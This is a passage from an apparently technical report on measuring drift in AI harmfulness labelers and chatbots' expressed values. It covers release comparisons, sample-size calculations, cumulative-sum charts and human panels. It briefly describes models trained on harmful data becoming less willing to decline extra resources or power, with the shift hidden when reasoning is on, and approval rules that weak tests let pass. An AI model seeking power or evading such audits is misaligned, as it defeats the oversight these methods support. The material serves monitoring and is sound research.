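Some change would appear even if the models were equally good, because 200 questions give only a rough estimate of a model's ability. To estimate this noise, Fan and colleagues calculated a single rate of correct answers across all three generations in a model line, for each test and wording. They then used that rate to simulate each generation's score 5,000 times. The simulated changes averaged 2.22 points, and the real changes were 3.6 times as large on average.

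A rough calculation shows where the 2.22 comes from. With a success rate of 55% on 200 questions, the standard error is 3.5 points. Averaging three independent wordings reduces it to 2.0, and taking the difference between two generations raises it to 2.9. The average size of a random change is about 0.8 times that, or 2.3 points.

This reference assumes that the three wordings give independent results, but a model that gets a question wrong in one wording will often get it wrong in the others. If the wordings always gave identical results, averaging them would not reduce the noise, and the reference would be about 4 points. Reusing the same questions for every generation cancels some of the noise, which lowers the reference. Fan and colleagues therefore present the 3.6 as a measure of size, not as a significance test. The real changes are still twice the 4-point reference, so the generations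 almost certainly differ.

They do not show a common trend, however. Scores fell in 19 of the 40 changes. These are the percentages of correct answers on the two safety tests:

| Line | Recognizing toxic statements | When to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Yi | 47.3 → 56.8 → 69.8 | 51.6 → 65.2 → 74.7 |
| Qwen | 71.3 → 66.0 → 61.7 | 74.2 → 65.5 → 63.7 |
| Mistral | 68.2 → 63.0 → 69.5 | 73.5 → 70.2 → 70.6 |
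| Gemma | 62.7 → 68.3 → 69.8 | 64.2 → 77.8 → 77.0 |

Yi improved twice on both tests, while Qwen got worse twice on both. Across all five tests, 9 of the 20 series moved in the same direction both times. If the three scores in each series came in random order, about 7 would do so.

These two tests come closest of all the audits to harmlessness labeling, because the model must judge a statement or request. But the percentage correct does not show the direction of the errors, so Qwen may have become stricter, more lenient, or less consistent. Fan and colleagues kept only the number of correct answers, so nobody can calculate the signed disagreement from their records.

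Some of the changes may also come from the test format. Answers were limited to 64 tokens, and one of the wordings asked the model to explain itself before giving its final choice. A newer model that writes longer explanations could reach the limit before it answers. This might have contributed to the drop in Qwen's score on the truthfulness test from 51.3% to 24.7% in one generation.

### Political answers over weeks and versions

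Frequent measurements show how a change unfolds more clearly than a comparison of two or three versions. For *Changing Tunes*, Nogueira, Große Perdekamp and colleagues (2026) asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 200 questions on 12 political topics every week for 36 weeks. The answers generally stayed neutral but moved slightly to the right, often when a company released a new version. The models also hedged more over time.

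If most of the change comes with new releases, 36 weekly measurements provide far fewer than 36 independent pieces of evidence, because the amount of evidence depends more on the number of releases than on the number of weeks.

More hedging can also look like a move to the right. Suppose a left-leaning answer scores −1, a neutral one 0 and a right-leaning one +1. If 20 out of 100 answers lean left, 4 lean right and 76 are neutral, the average is −0.16. The next version hedges on half of the questions where the old one took a side, leaving 10 left-leaning answers and 2 right-leaning ones. The average rises to −0.08, although left-leaning answers still outnumber right-leaning ones by five to one. An audit should therefore report the share of neutral answers separately from the balance among the rest.

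A model's willingness to answer opinion questions can change within three months. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, 2023) gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 1,506 such questions in March and June 2023. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of them in March but only 22.1% in June. GPT-3.5 answered almost all of them both times, but 27% of its opinions changed.

A person or an AI classifier must also place free-text answers on a political scale. A classifier that changed partway through 36 weeks could create an apparent drift, so researchers should score all the saved answers with one fixed version. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues asked 12 models more than 12,000 questions over more than 100 days. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and tracked its distance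 from a reference answer. This method doesn't require political ratings, but the distance alone shows only that an answer changed, not whether it moved left or right.

A sudden change can also look gradual. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations to score 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5, twice a day for 30 days. For Mistral's chatbot, the average difference between two answers rose steadily with the time between them, from 0.67 points for answers a day apart to about 1.0 for answers 25 days apart. Most of that rise came from Mistral moving the account to a new version of its service on day 15, after which the chatbot's scores were milder and its confidence lower.

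The slope appears because answers further apart in time are more likely to fall on opposite sides of the change. Only 3% of the pairs one day apart do so, compared with half of the pairs 10 days apart and all of the pairs 16 days apart. A plot of daily averages shows the jump clearly, so it is worth checking before fitting a trend to suspected slow drift.

Comparisons of model versions cover a longer period but with fewer time points. In *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, Aksoy, Weber and colleagues (2026) gave political questionnaires to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, and collected 4,000 answers. They used dated versions so that others could identify the exact models. The newer models appeared less left-leaning, although they still had progressive personality profiles. Researchers can score agreement with a fixed statement from a key, without an AI judge.

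The move away from the left may not have lasted. The blog post *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* notes that GPT-5.6 is the furthest left of the models on a public tracker, on both economic and social questions, while GPT-4o is among the most moderate. The tracker uses its own method, so its results aren't directly comparable with the series by Aksoy and colleagues, but they are evidence against a steady move to the right.

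Questionnaire scores can also depend on details unrelated to the model's age. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues found that prompt phrasing significantly influenced scores on this widely used questionnaire. The language of the test can matter too. In *Same Model, Different Politics?*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave three generations of OpenAI models the questionnaire in English and Spanish because earlier studies of drift had generally assumed that language made no difference.

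### Moral dilemmas with a human baseline

Political questionnaires measure a model's positions but don't establish what those positions should be, so some researchers compare models with people. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave 21 models 116 short scenes, such as a student copying a classmate's exam answers. A representative sample of Americans had rated the same scenes for a 2015 study.

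Most of the scenes represent one of six moral concerns: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Others show someone merely breaking a social convention. The models rated each scene from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong), so no AI classifier had to interpret their answers. For each concern, Kirgis calculated

Δ = average of (model's rating − average human rating)

A positive Δ, much like a positive signed disagreement, means the model was stricter than people. On average, models were stricter about care, fairness and liberty, and more lenient about loyalty, authority and sanctity. Averaging all 116 scenes together would have partly hidden both differences.

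For almost every company, larger and more capable models were further from the human ratings. Kirgis describes this as a possibly concerning drift, but the evidence for a trend over time is weak because it comes from models' positions on a two-dimensional plot, and size, ability and release date are hard to separate. The human ratings were also about ten years old, and Americans' standards may have changed since.

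An older study, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024), found the opposite relation with size. Among open models, larger ones were closer to human preferences. The study gave 52 models dilemmas in which a self-driving car must choose whom to spare, and most models faced either 10,000 or 50,000 dilemmas. The two studies used different models and dilemmas, so their results may conflict only because closeness to human preferences depends on the question.

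Updates had no consistent effect. The change from Claude 3 Sonnet to 3.5 Sonnet brought the model closer to people, while the change from Claude 3 Haiku to 3.5 Haiku moved it further away. The measure of closeness was the distance across nine preferences:

D = √( Σ (model's preference − human preference)² )

A drift audit that measures only the distance between a model's preferences and people's can make a large reversal look small. On a scale where positive numbers favor pedestrians over passengers, people scored 0.1, one version of Gemini 1.5 Flash scored −0.7, and a later version scored +0.7. The model's score moved by 1.4, but its distance from the human score fell only from 0.8 to 0.6, which such an audit would record as a modest improvement.

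The choice of test can also determine whether a model looks stable. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto found that GPT-4's choices barely changed from March 2023 to January 2024, a period that includes the months in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou saw GPT-4 stop answering most opinion questions.

### Whether expressed values predict harmlessness labels

Most value audits ask a model for its own opinions or observe its replies, whereas a labeler judges other models' responses under written rules. A chatbot that often warns users about risks may not judge another model's responses strictly.

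Evidence from tasks other than harmlessness labeling suggests that a model's general opinions may not reliably predict its verdicts on specific cases. Vasilyev cites a 2026 study by Joel Barmettler that found models' abstract political positions did not predict how they voted on concrete referendums. Kirgis cites research that found significant inconsistencies between models' answers to an abstract moral questionnaire and their ratings of specific scenes. If this also holds for harmlessness labeling, asking a model for its opinions is a poor substitute for testing its labels.

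Another weakness of averages over ordinary conversations is that few of those conversations involve harm. In *Values in the Wild*, Claude strongly resisted the user in only 3.0% of conversations, typically when the task was likely to break Anthropic's rules. If a new model became half a standard deviation more cautious in those conversations and did not change in the others, its overall average would move by only 0.015 standard deviations, less than a twentieth of the difference between the two versions of Opus. A labeler's standard for borderline requests could therefore change considerably without visibly changing the average.

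A developer could test directly whether changes in expressed values accompany changes in labels by having each new model answer the value questions and label the anchor set. This would take many releases, because with eight changes between generations, as in the audit of four open model lines, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 to be distinguishable from chance. Until someone does this, a shift in expressed values is a reason to examine the labels, but it can't be used to estimate how far they have moved.

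### When the model behind a name changes

All of these comparisons assume that a model's name refers to the same thing each time. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested this assumption with a fairness audit. Models read a start-up's pitch and decided how much to invest, while the founder's name and university varied. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, a year later, and again five weeks after that, making 248,400 calls in total.

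Of the four models in the original audit, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name and through the same service a year later. On identical prompts, the advantage it gave founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and the advantage it gave founders with French names fell from 0.30 to zero. A joint test of nine such effects showed that the overall pattern had changed, although no single effect passed the strictest test. Five weeks later, the advantage for elite universities was 0.38, so it had changed much more over the year than between the two recent runs.

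Facchini distinguishes two ways in which an audit result can expire:

- In version drift, the company keeps the model but changes how it runs, for example by altering safety filters or default settings.
- In product drift, the company replaces or withdraws the model. From October 2026, for instance, Google sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

An outsider often cannot tell which of these happened. Facchini also had no record of which model OpenAI's service reported using in 2025, so the identity of the earlier GPT-4.1 has to be inferred from the code that made the requests.

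The bias toward founders from elite universities persisted in all 16 runs, across models from five companies, though its size and form changed. DeepSeek's older model mainly offered these founders more money, while its successor mainly funded them more often. An auditor who relied on the older result would correctly expect a bias in the newer model, but would look for it in the amount offered rather than in how often founders were funded.

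The unit of measurement can also change the apparent direction of drift. Between two Mistral models, the elite advantage rose from 0.23 to 0.51 standard deviations but fell in euros, from about €24,000 to €20,000. The standardized figure rose because the newer model's investments varied much less. Anthropic's value scales also use standard deviations, so a comparison over several years should report the spread of the scores as well as the averages.

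Some changes are temporary. Vasilyev found that Opus 5 became noticeably more neutral on five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5. The share of presidential actions that it scored zero rose to 8% at one setting and 14% at another, compared with at most 2.5% at other times. It returned to normal on the day of the release, for reasons Vasilyev could not identify. A researcher who tested Opus 5 on one of those days and Opus 5.5 a week later could have mistaken the end of this episode for a difference between the two models.

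Rerunning the old model on the same day as the new one would reduce this risk, but companies often make that impossible by changing or retiring the old model. Facchini found that companies promised between zero and six months' notice before doing so, while New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends frequent, continuous monitoring because researchers usually cannot recover a chatbot's past answers.

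### What it would take to blame the labels

Even a well-measured shift between two releases does not show that AI labels caused it. Companies usually change several things at once, and each can move a model's values:

- **Size:** *Large Means Left* (2025) reports that political bias increases with a model's number of parameters. Size is not the whole explanation for changes between releases, though. In the audit by Fan and colleagues, scores changed by an average of 7.68 points when the size stayed the same and 8.54 when it did not.
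- **Deliberate decisions:** OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* reports 30% less political bias in GPT-5 than in earlier models and describes continuing work to reduce it. Some of the movement that Aksoy and colleagues measured may therefore be intentional. Anthropic likewise takes a slightly different approach to character training for each Claude model.
- **Training data:** Kamal and colleagues found that extra training on politically neutral text moved questionnaire scores no differently from training on political text. A shift after a round of training is therefore not evidence that the labels in that round favored one side.
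- **Training method:** Bhatia and colleagues trained models on answers that opposed the death penalty, using three methods. The probability of an opposing answer rose by 0.49 with one method and 0.23 with another, and did not change with the third.

Outsiders cannot separate these causes, because companies rarely publish the intermediate versions of their models. Even Anthropic, which has its own records, does not yet understand why Claude's values differ between models. To attribute a shift to AI labels, a developer would need:

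- a saved copy of the model after each stage of training
- the source of every label, including the exact version of the labeler and the text of its rules
- a record of the other training data, including any answers written by older models
- a dated list of intended changes to the model's behavior
- working copies of earlier labelers

Suppose that a new model is 6 points more cautious than its predecessor on some test. The developer tests the saved copies and finds that 1 point appeared in pretraining, 3 in supervised training and 2 in preference training. It then repeats the preference training from the same starting point, with the same pairs of responses but different labels:

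| Labels used in preference training | Added caution |
|---|---|
| Current AI labeler | 2.0 points |
| First AI labeler | 1.6 points |
| Human raters | 0.5 points |

Replacing human labels with AI labels accounts for 1.5 of the 2 points. Of that 1.5, 0.4 comes from the difference between the first labeler and the current one, and could be drift. The other 1.1 comes from a bias that the first labeler already had. A difference of 0.4 could easily come from chance, so the developer would need to repeat each run with several random seeds. The developer would also need to check whether the labelers' rules had changed.

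This experiment could still underestimate the effect of AI labels if older models wrote some of the answers used in supervised training. Part of the 3 points from that stage may then come from the labels that trained those models. To find out, the developer would have to replace those answers and repeat the supervised stage as well.

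## How small a steady bias each method can detect

Error in the estimates from anchor sets, fresh samples, human panels and value audits limits how small a drift each method can detect. This section compares the methods using a hypothetical labeler that initially marks 30% of responses as harmful. That share rises by 0.5 percentage points each round, reaching 35% after ten rounds, while the rules and the real harmfulness of the responses stay the same. The sample sizes for this case are calculated from standard formulas, not taken from published results.

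Every test here has 80% power and gives a false alarm 5% of the time, counting shifts in both directions. For such a test,

smallest detectable shift = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

A result is significant beyond 1.96 standard errors. Because chance can make a measurement smaller than the true bias, the bias must be another 0.84 standard errors larger for 80% of measurements to pass that threshold.

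*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses the same rule to state the precision of a behavioral test. Kaplan trained two small open models on medical advice, some of it deliberately harmful, and measured how their behavior changed. With 30 questions in six wordings each, the smallest change the test could detect in how often a model declined extra resources or power was about 3 to 11 points. With 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable change in how often a model refused was 11 to 23 points, and 14.7 points was typical. Halving the error takes four times the data, so lowering that typical figure to half a point would take about 30,000 requests.

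### One round against ten

Two labelers that score the same anchors can be compared item by item. Anchors on which they agree add nothing to the difference, so the noise comes only from labels that change. If D is the share of anchors with a different label and δ is the net shift, the number of anchors needed is about

n = 7.84 × D / δ²

where 7.84 is 2.8 squared. Suppose that neighboring labelers differ on 5% of anchors, with 2.75% changing from harmless to harmful and 2.25% changing back. The net shift is 0.5 points, and detecting it takes 7.84 × 0.05 / 0.005², or about 15,700 anchors.

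Now suppose that the first and last labelers differ on 15% of anchors, with 10% changing to harmful and 5% to harmless. Detecting the total shift of 5 points takes 7.84 × 0.15 / 0.05², or about 470 anchors. If the share of changed labels grows evenly between the first round and the tenth, a baseline comparison needs these numbers:

| Rounds since the first labeler | Total shift | Changed labels | Anchors needed |
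|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 points | 5% | 15,700 |
| 2 | 1.0 points | 6.1% | 4,800 |
| 5 | 2.5 points | 9.4% | 1,200 |
| 10 | 5.0 points | 15% | 470 |

An adjacent comparison needs 15,700 anchors in every round. With only 470, it has about an 8% chance of a significant result each time. If the ten tests are independent, a drifting labeler has about a 45% chance of producing no significant results, compared with 60% for a labeler that never changes. Ten nonsignificant results are therefore almost no evidence against drift.

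The assumption that 5% of labels change in one round is probably too low. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gives 5% as the typical rate at which Claude or Gemini changes its own safety verdict when rerun, so the assumption doesn't allow for real differences between models. When Li replaced one Gemini model with another, between 16% and 37% of scores changed, depending on the quality scored, though those scales had more than two values, which made small changes easier. In Zhang and Yang's comparison of two GPT versions, 12.5% of the anchors received a different pass-or-fail verdict. At that rate, detecting a half-point shift in one round would take about 39,000 anchors. Comparing against the baseline takes fewer. Even if a third of the labels had changed after ten rounds, about 1,000 anchors would be enough to detect the total shift of 5 points.

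*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* also includes a power calculation, which estimates that 185 items are enough to detect a rise in changed verdicts from 5% to 10%, and 477 to detect a rise from 5% to 8%. These tests could show that a labeler had become less consistent with its earlier verdicts, but not whether it had become stricter.

Comparing probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels can reduce the noise. If a labeler gives a response a 48% probability of being harmful and its successor gives 52%, the label flips even though the assessment barely changed. If the probability typically changes by 10 points per item, the variance is 0.01. This replaces D, and detecting a half-point shift in the average takes about 3,100 anchors.

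Commonly recommended sample sizes are much smaller than any of these figures. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests 100 items as a default for checking whether a model's labels have drifted. In the invented case, 100 anchors would detect the full 5-point shift only about a quarter of the time, though they would be adequate for detecting a sudden change of 11 points or more.

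All these calculations assume the anchors are independent. In Kaplan's data, similar answers to different wordings of one question multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. A set of 15,700 anchors that included many rewordings could therefore give only as much precision as about 5,200 independent ones.

### How ten acceptable releases add up

A release check usually tests whether a new model is close enough to the old one. Suppose a developer accepts any labeler within 1 point of its predecessor, and each of ten successive labelers shifts by half a point in the same direction. Even a perfectly accurate check would approve all ten, although the total shift would reach 5 points.

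Noise makes a poorly designed check more permissive. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, compare two rules for approving an updated model:

- The first approves the update unless the data show a decline larger than the tolerance.
- The second approves it only if the data rule out a decline larger than the tolerance.

Suppose a model has become 20 points worse, the tolerance is 5 points, and the standard error is 10 points. The first rule approves the model about 56% of the time, and the second approves it less than 0.1% of the time. The first rule becomes easier to pass as the measurement becomes less precise, so a developer could make approval more likely by testing fewer items.

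Passing the stricter rule requires more data. With 470 anchors and 5% changed labels, the standard error of an adjacent comparison is about 1.03 points, and a 90% interval extends 1.7 points on either side of the estimate. That interval is too wide to confirm a 1-point tolerance, even if the measured difference is zero. Confirming it would take about 1,350 anchors, and more if the measured difference is not zero.

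Better measurement alone doesn't stop small accepted changes from accumulating. Zhang, Wu and Qian suggest comparing every release with a fixed reference or limiting the total change. The labeler in the invented case would reach a total limit of 3 points after six rounds.

Medical regulators face the same problem in drug trials, where a new treatment may win approval by being not much worse than the current one, then become the standard for the next trial. Researchers call the resulting decline bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They tracked the share of sick patients the software correctly identified and the share of healthy patients it correctly cleared. Each update lowered one share by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the next update did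 the reverse, so every two updates lowered both shares by 1.25 points.

With a tolerance of 5 points, a policy that compared each update only with the last approved version let both measures fall well below their starting values. Policies that compared each update with every earlier approved version limited the decline.

Comparing updates only with the first version was not enough either. In another simulation, the updates improved steadily at first and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. This baseline policy performed about as badly as approving every update, because models that had lost their recent gains still compared well with the original. Similarly, if the first labeler produced a 3-point excess of harmful labels, later versions could correct the excess and then drift back to it, and a comparison with the first labeler would show no change. Keeping a few intermediate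 labelers as additional references would reveal the reversal.

### Trends in fresh samples

A developer without anchors can still track the harmful rate in new samples of responses. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, the number of items needed in each sample is

n = 7.84 × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / δ²

Detecting a rise from 30% to 35% takes about 1,370 items per sample, while detecting a rise from 30% to 30.5% takes about 132,000. A half-point change is easier to detect when harmful labels are rare, because rates near zero vary less between samples. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing 0.4% from 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

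A developer can avoid much of this loss of sensitivity by having the old and new labelers score the same fresh responses, so that the anchor formula applies. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that when two releases have run the same test cases, treating them as independent discards information.

#### Fitting a line

Several small measurements can together reveal a trend that no single pair would show. Suppose that the developer measures the rate on 1,000 new responses for the first labeler and after each of the ten rounds. Each of the 11 rates has a standard error of about 1.48 points. The standard error of the slope of a straight line through them is

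1.48 / √( Σ (t − t̄)² ) = 1.48 / √110 ≈ 0.14 points per round

where t is the round number and t̄ is its average. The smallest detectable slope is about 0.4 points per round. The true slope of 0.5 is about 3.5 standard errors from zero, so the power is about 94%. A comparison of only the first and last samples would have 67% power.

The test has only about 30% power after five rounds and doesn't pass 80% until the ninth. By then, a developer would have trained nine models on increasingly biased labels.

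Fitting a line detects a steady rise better than looking for an unbroken one. In the invented case, the true rate rises every round, but noise would make the measured rate fall in about 40% of rounds. *Run Charts Revisited*, a simulation study of quality monitoring in health care, questions whether the usual rule of looking for consecutive rises or falls should be used at all, because it performed so poorly. Rules based on how long the data stayed on one side of the median worked better for moderate and large changes.

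#### Cumulative-sum charts

A cumulative-sum chart lets a developer check for a trend after every round without choosing an end date. It keeps the same kind of running total as the Page–Hinkley test, with the starting rate as the expected value and every quantity measured in standard errors. The allowance for noise is usually written k, and the limit that triggers an alarm is written h. One total tracks rises in the rate, and a second tracks falls.

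The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares the cumulative-sum chart with a standard control chart, which tests each measurement separately. After a sudden shift of half a standard deviation, the cumulative-sum chart takes 38 measurements on average to raise an alarm, and the standard chart takes 155. The cumulative-sum chart also raises fewer false alarms, about one in 465 measurements compared with one in 370.

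Slow drift needs its own calculation, because the shift starts near zero and grows. Bissell (1984), in *The Performance of Control Charts and Cusums Under Linear Trend*, was an early study of this case. R Documentation's *xDcusum.arl*, a manual page for statistical software, lists average waiting times from a 1992 study, for a chart with k = 0.25 and h = 8:

| Drift per measurement, in standard errors | Average measurements before an alarm |
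|---|---|
| 0.01 | 52 |
| 0.05 | 21 |
| 0.1 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 7 |

With 1,000 items per round, half a point is about 0.34 standard errors, so an alarm would take roughly eight rounds. With 100 items per round, it would take about 15. The wait less than doubles because the drift keeps growing while the chart runs.

These waiting times assume that the developer knows the starting rate exactly. An estimate from only 1,000 items could easily be off by one standard error. The chart would then add about 0.75 per round even if the labeler had not changed, and would give a false alarm after about 11 rounds. The developer should measure the starting rate on a much larger sample than those used in later rounds. The published times also assume independent errors, so they don't apply directly to a fixed anchor set, where the same unusual items affect every round.

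The level at which a chart starts counting also affects how small a drift it can detect. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) applied a cumulative-sum chart to a simulated gradual increase in a model's unfairness. The chart added up only the amount by which the unfairness measure exceeded 0.11, which was an accepted limit of 0.1 plus a small allowance. This design suits enforcing a limit, but drift below the limit adds nothing to the total. If a harmfulness chart began counting 3 points above the starting rate, it would typically accumulate little or nothing in the first six rounds of the invented case.

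#### A shift or a steady bias

Even a well-measured trend may not come from a steady push. Suppose that each round adds a real but random change with a standard deviation of 1 point, on top of the half-point bias. A developer with unlimited data could measure every change exactly and would still need about 31 rounds to show that their average was not zero:

7.84 × (1 / 0.5)² ≈ 31

More items per round would not reduce that number. The uncertainty can be much larger between commercial releases. In the audit by Fan and colleagues, the interval around the share of declining scores ran from 37.5% to 52.5%, so 40 large changes were too few to establish whether scores tended to rise. A developer may be able to show that a labeler is 5 points stricter than the first one long before anyone can show that the next round will add another half-point. The developer should act on the 5-point difference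 without waiting for evidence about the next round.

### When more items do not help a human panel

Fresh panels add the differences between people to the differences between items. Suppose that raters' personal harmful rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, so that many people who see the same responses mark between 20% and 40% of them as harmful. If two panels have m different raters each, the standard error of the difference in their average severity is

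10 × √(2 / m)

With panels of 20 raters, differences between raters alone give the measured shift a standard error of about 3.2 points, however many items they label. The smallest shift these panels can reliably detect is about 8.9 points, so they would probably miss even the total drift from ten rounds. Detecting a 5-point shift takes about 63 raters per panel, and detecting a half-point shift takes about 6,300. These rater counts are minimums, because using a finite number of items adds more noise.

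A standard deviation of 10 points is realistic. In the human audit of 726 prompts, the estimated spread in raters' severity corresponds to about 9 points around a 30% harmful rate, after allowing for the large differences between prompts.

Many human evaluations use far smaller panels. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) simulated studies in which people rate text written by language models, allowing for variation in both the raters and the items. The most common design at one major conference had three raters and 100 items. With the variation typical of most of the datasets, that design was underpowered for true differences smaller than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the invented case, two separate panels of three would do no better, detecting only shifts of about 23 points or more.

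Inviting the same raters back greatly reduces the problem, because a harsh person tends to be harsh both times. If r is the correlation between their severity in the two rounds, the standard error becomes

10 × √( 2(1 − r) / m )

With r = 0.8, the error for 20 raters falls from 3.2 to 1.4 points. Thirteen returning raters would be enough to detect a 5-point shift. Using the same raters again does not correct for a change in standards that they all share.

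Re-rating old items corrects for a shared change but adds some noise. If two panels give different labels to 20% of the old items, the standard error of the measured difference between the panels is √(0.2/n), or about 2 percentage points for 500 old items and 1 for 2,000. Using more items helps here because re-rating measures how these two panels differ, rather than how raters differ in general.

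### The floor in value audits

An audit of expressed values can have hundreds of thousands of conversations and still fail to detect a small drift. Sampling noise shrinks as the audit grows, but errors that affect the whole audit do not. If such errors have a standard deviation of s, the smallest detectable shift is

2.8 × √( sampling variance + s² )

One source of these errors is an AI classifier that changes between audits. Suppose the classifier marks answers as cautious or not, the true share of cautious answers rises from 30% to 35% over ten rounds, and updates to the classifier move the measured share by 2 points up or down. With 1,000 answers per audit, the smallest detectable shift is 8.1 points. With 100,000 answers it is 5.6 points, which is still larger than the 5-point drift.

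A change in what users ask about can look like drift in the model. Suppose that a chatbot gives warnings in 50% of medical conversations and 10% of others. If medical conversations rise from 20% to 25% of the total between two audits, the overall rate of warnings rises from 18% to 20%, even though the model has not changed. A larger sample would only make the estimate of this misleading rise more precise. Weighting both audits to the same mix of topics would remove this error.

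Running a model on different equipment can also limit how small a bias is detectable. Kaplan found that an unmodified model's results varied by up to about 3 points between servers, and warns against treating differences of that size as drift when the models ran on different servers. Running both models on the same server at the same time avoids this problem.

Random errors by the classifier were a smaller problem. When Kaplan scored the same 600 replies twice, 98.5% of the labels matched, and the classifier accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in comparisons. Kaplan also argues that a classifier's consistent biases largely cancel when it scores both the old and the new model. The comparison will still miss a change that the classifier cannot detect at all.

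The audited model's settings can hide large changes. Kaplan trained one version of the open model Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful and compared it with a version trained only on correct advice. When the models reasoned before answering, the version trained on harmful advice declined extra resources or power only 1.2 points less often, and the data ruled out a difference of more than about 3 points. With reasoning off, the gap was 30 points. Asking more questions with reasoning on would not have revealed this gap. An audit of a labeler should use the same reasoning setting as production, and should also test the other setting if someone might switch to it.

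### Drift in one category

A large change in a small category may barely move the overall rate. Suppose 5% of responses are about medicines and the half-point drift affects only those. After ten rounds, the harmful rate for medicines has risen by 5 points, but the overall rate by only 0.25 points. Detecting that overall change would take about 530,000 fresh responses per sample. A developer who tested only responses about medicines would need about 1,370 per sample, if the harmful rate for those responses also started at 30%.

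Anchor sets have the same problem. A random set of 470 items would contain about 24 medical items, but detecting the shift takes about 470 of them. The set therefore needs extra items from the categories that matter.

Kaplan saw this dilution in a preliminary test of seven kinds of behavior. Two showed clear shifts, but the overall score did not move. Because choosing the largest effects tends to exaggerate them, Kaplan wrote new questions for those two before the main experiment. The estimated shift in self-interested behavior then fell from about 18 points to 12. A developer who finds drift in one of many categories should likewise confirm it on new items.

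Testing many categories produces more false alarms, just as repeated checking does. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This raises the threshold from 1.96 to 3.02 standard errors, so detecting a 5-point shift takes about 900 anchors per category instead of 470, or about 18,000 across all 20 categories.

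Whether the correction is needed depends on what the developer wants to know. Zhang, Wu and Qian show that it is unnecessary when a release must pass a separate test in every category, because one unsafe category is enough to block approval. But requiring a pass in every category raises the chance of rejecting a good model. In their simulations with 512 examples per category, a model that was safe in every category was approved 96% of the time with one category, 69% with eight and 24% with 32. With 2,048 examples per category, it was approved nearly every time.

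With 512 examples per category, the rule that approves any model without proven harm approved a harmful model 93% of the time with one category and 99.7% of the time with 32. The rate rose because the correction for multiple tests made harm harder to prove. The stricter rule approved the same model less than 3% of the time.

### The methods side by side

The figures in this table are for the invented case. They assume independent items and the disagreement rates and rater severity given above.

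| Method | What it detects | Main confounder | Sample needed | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors, adjacent comparison | Change in the labeler over one round | Variation when the same labeler is rerun | 15,700 anchors for 0.5 points | Small changes that add up |
| Anchors, baseline comparison | Total change since the first labeler | Intended rule changes and real improvement | 470 anchors for 5 points | Topics missing from the set, and leaked anchors |
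| Two fresh samples of AI labels | Change in the harmful rate | Changes in users or in the chatbot | 1,370 items each for 5 points; 132,000 each for 0.5 | Labeler and chatbot changes that cancel out |
| Trend over 11 fresh samples | Steady rise or fall | Changes in the mix of items | 1,000 items each for 0.5 points per round | Drift in the first few rounds |
| Two fresh human panels | Change in the gap between labeler and people | Differences in raters' severity | At least 63 raters each for 5 points | Labeler and people moving together |
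| Value audit | Change in the values a chatbot expresses | Changes in the classifier, the users or other training | No sample is large enough for 5 points if s is 2 points | Label changes that do not affect the chatbot's answers |
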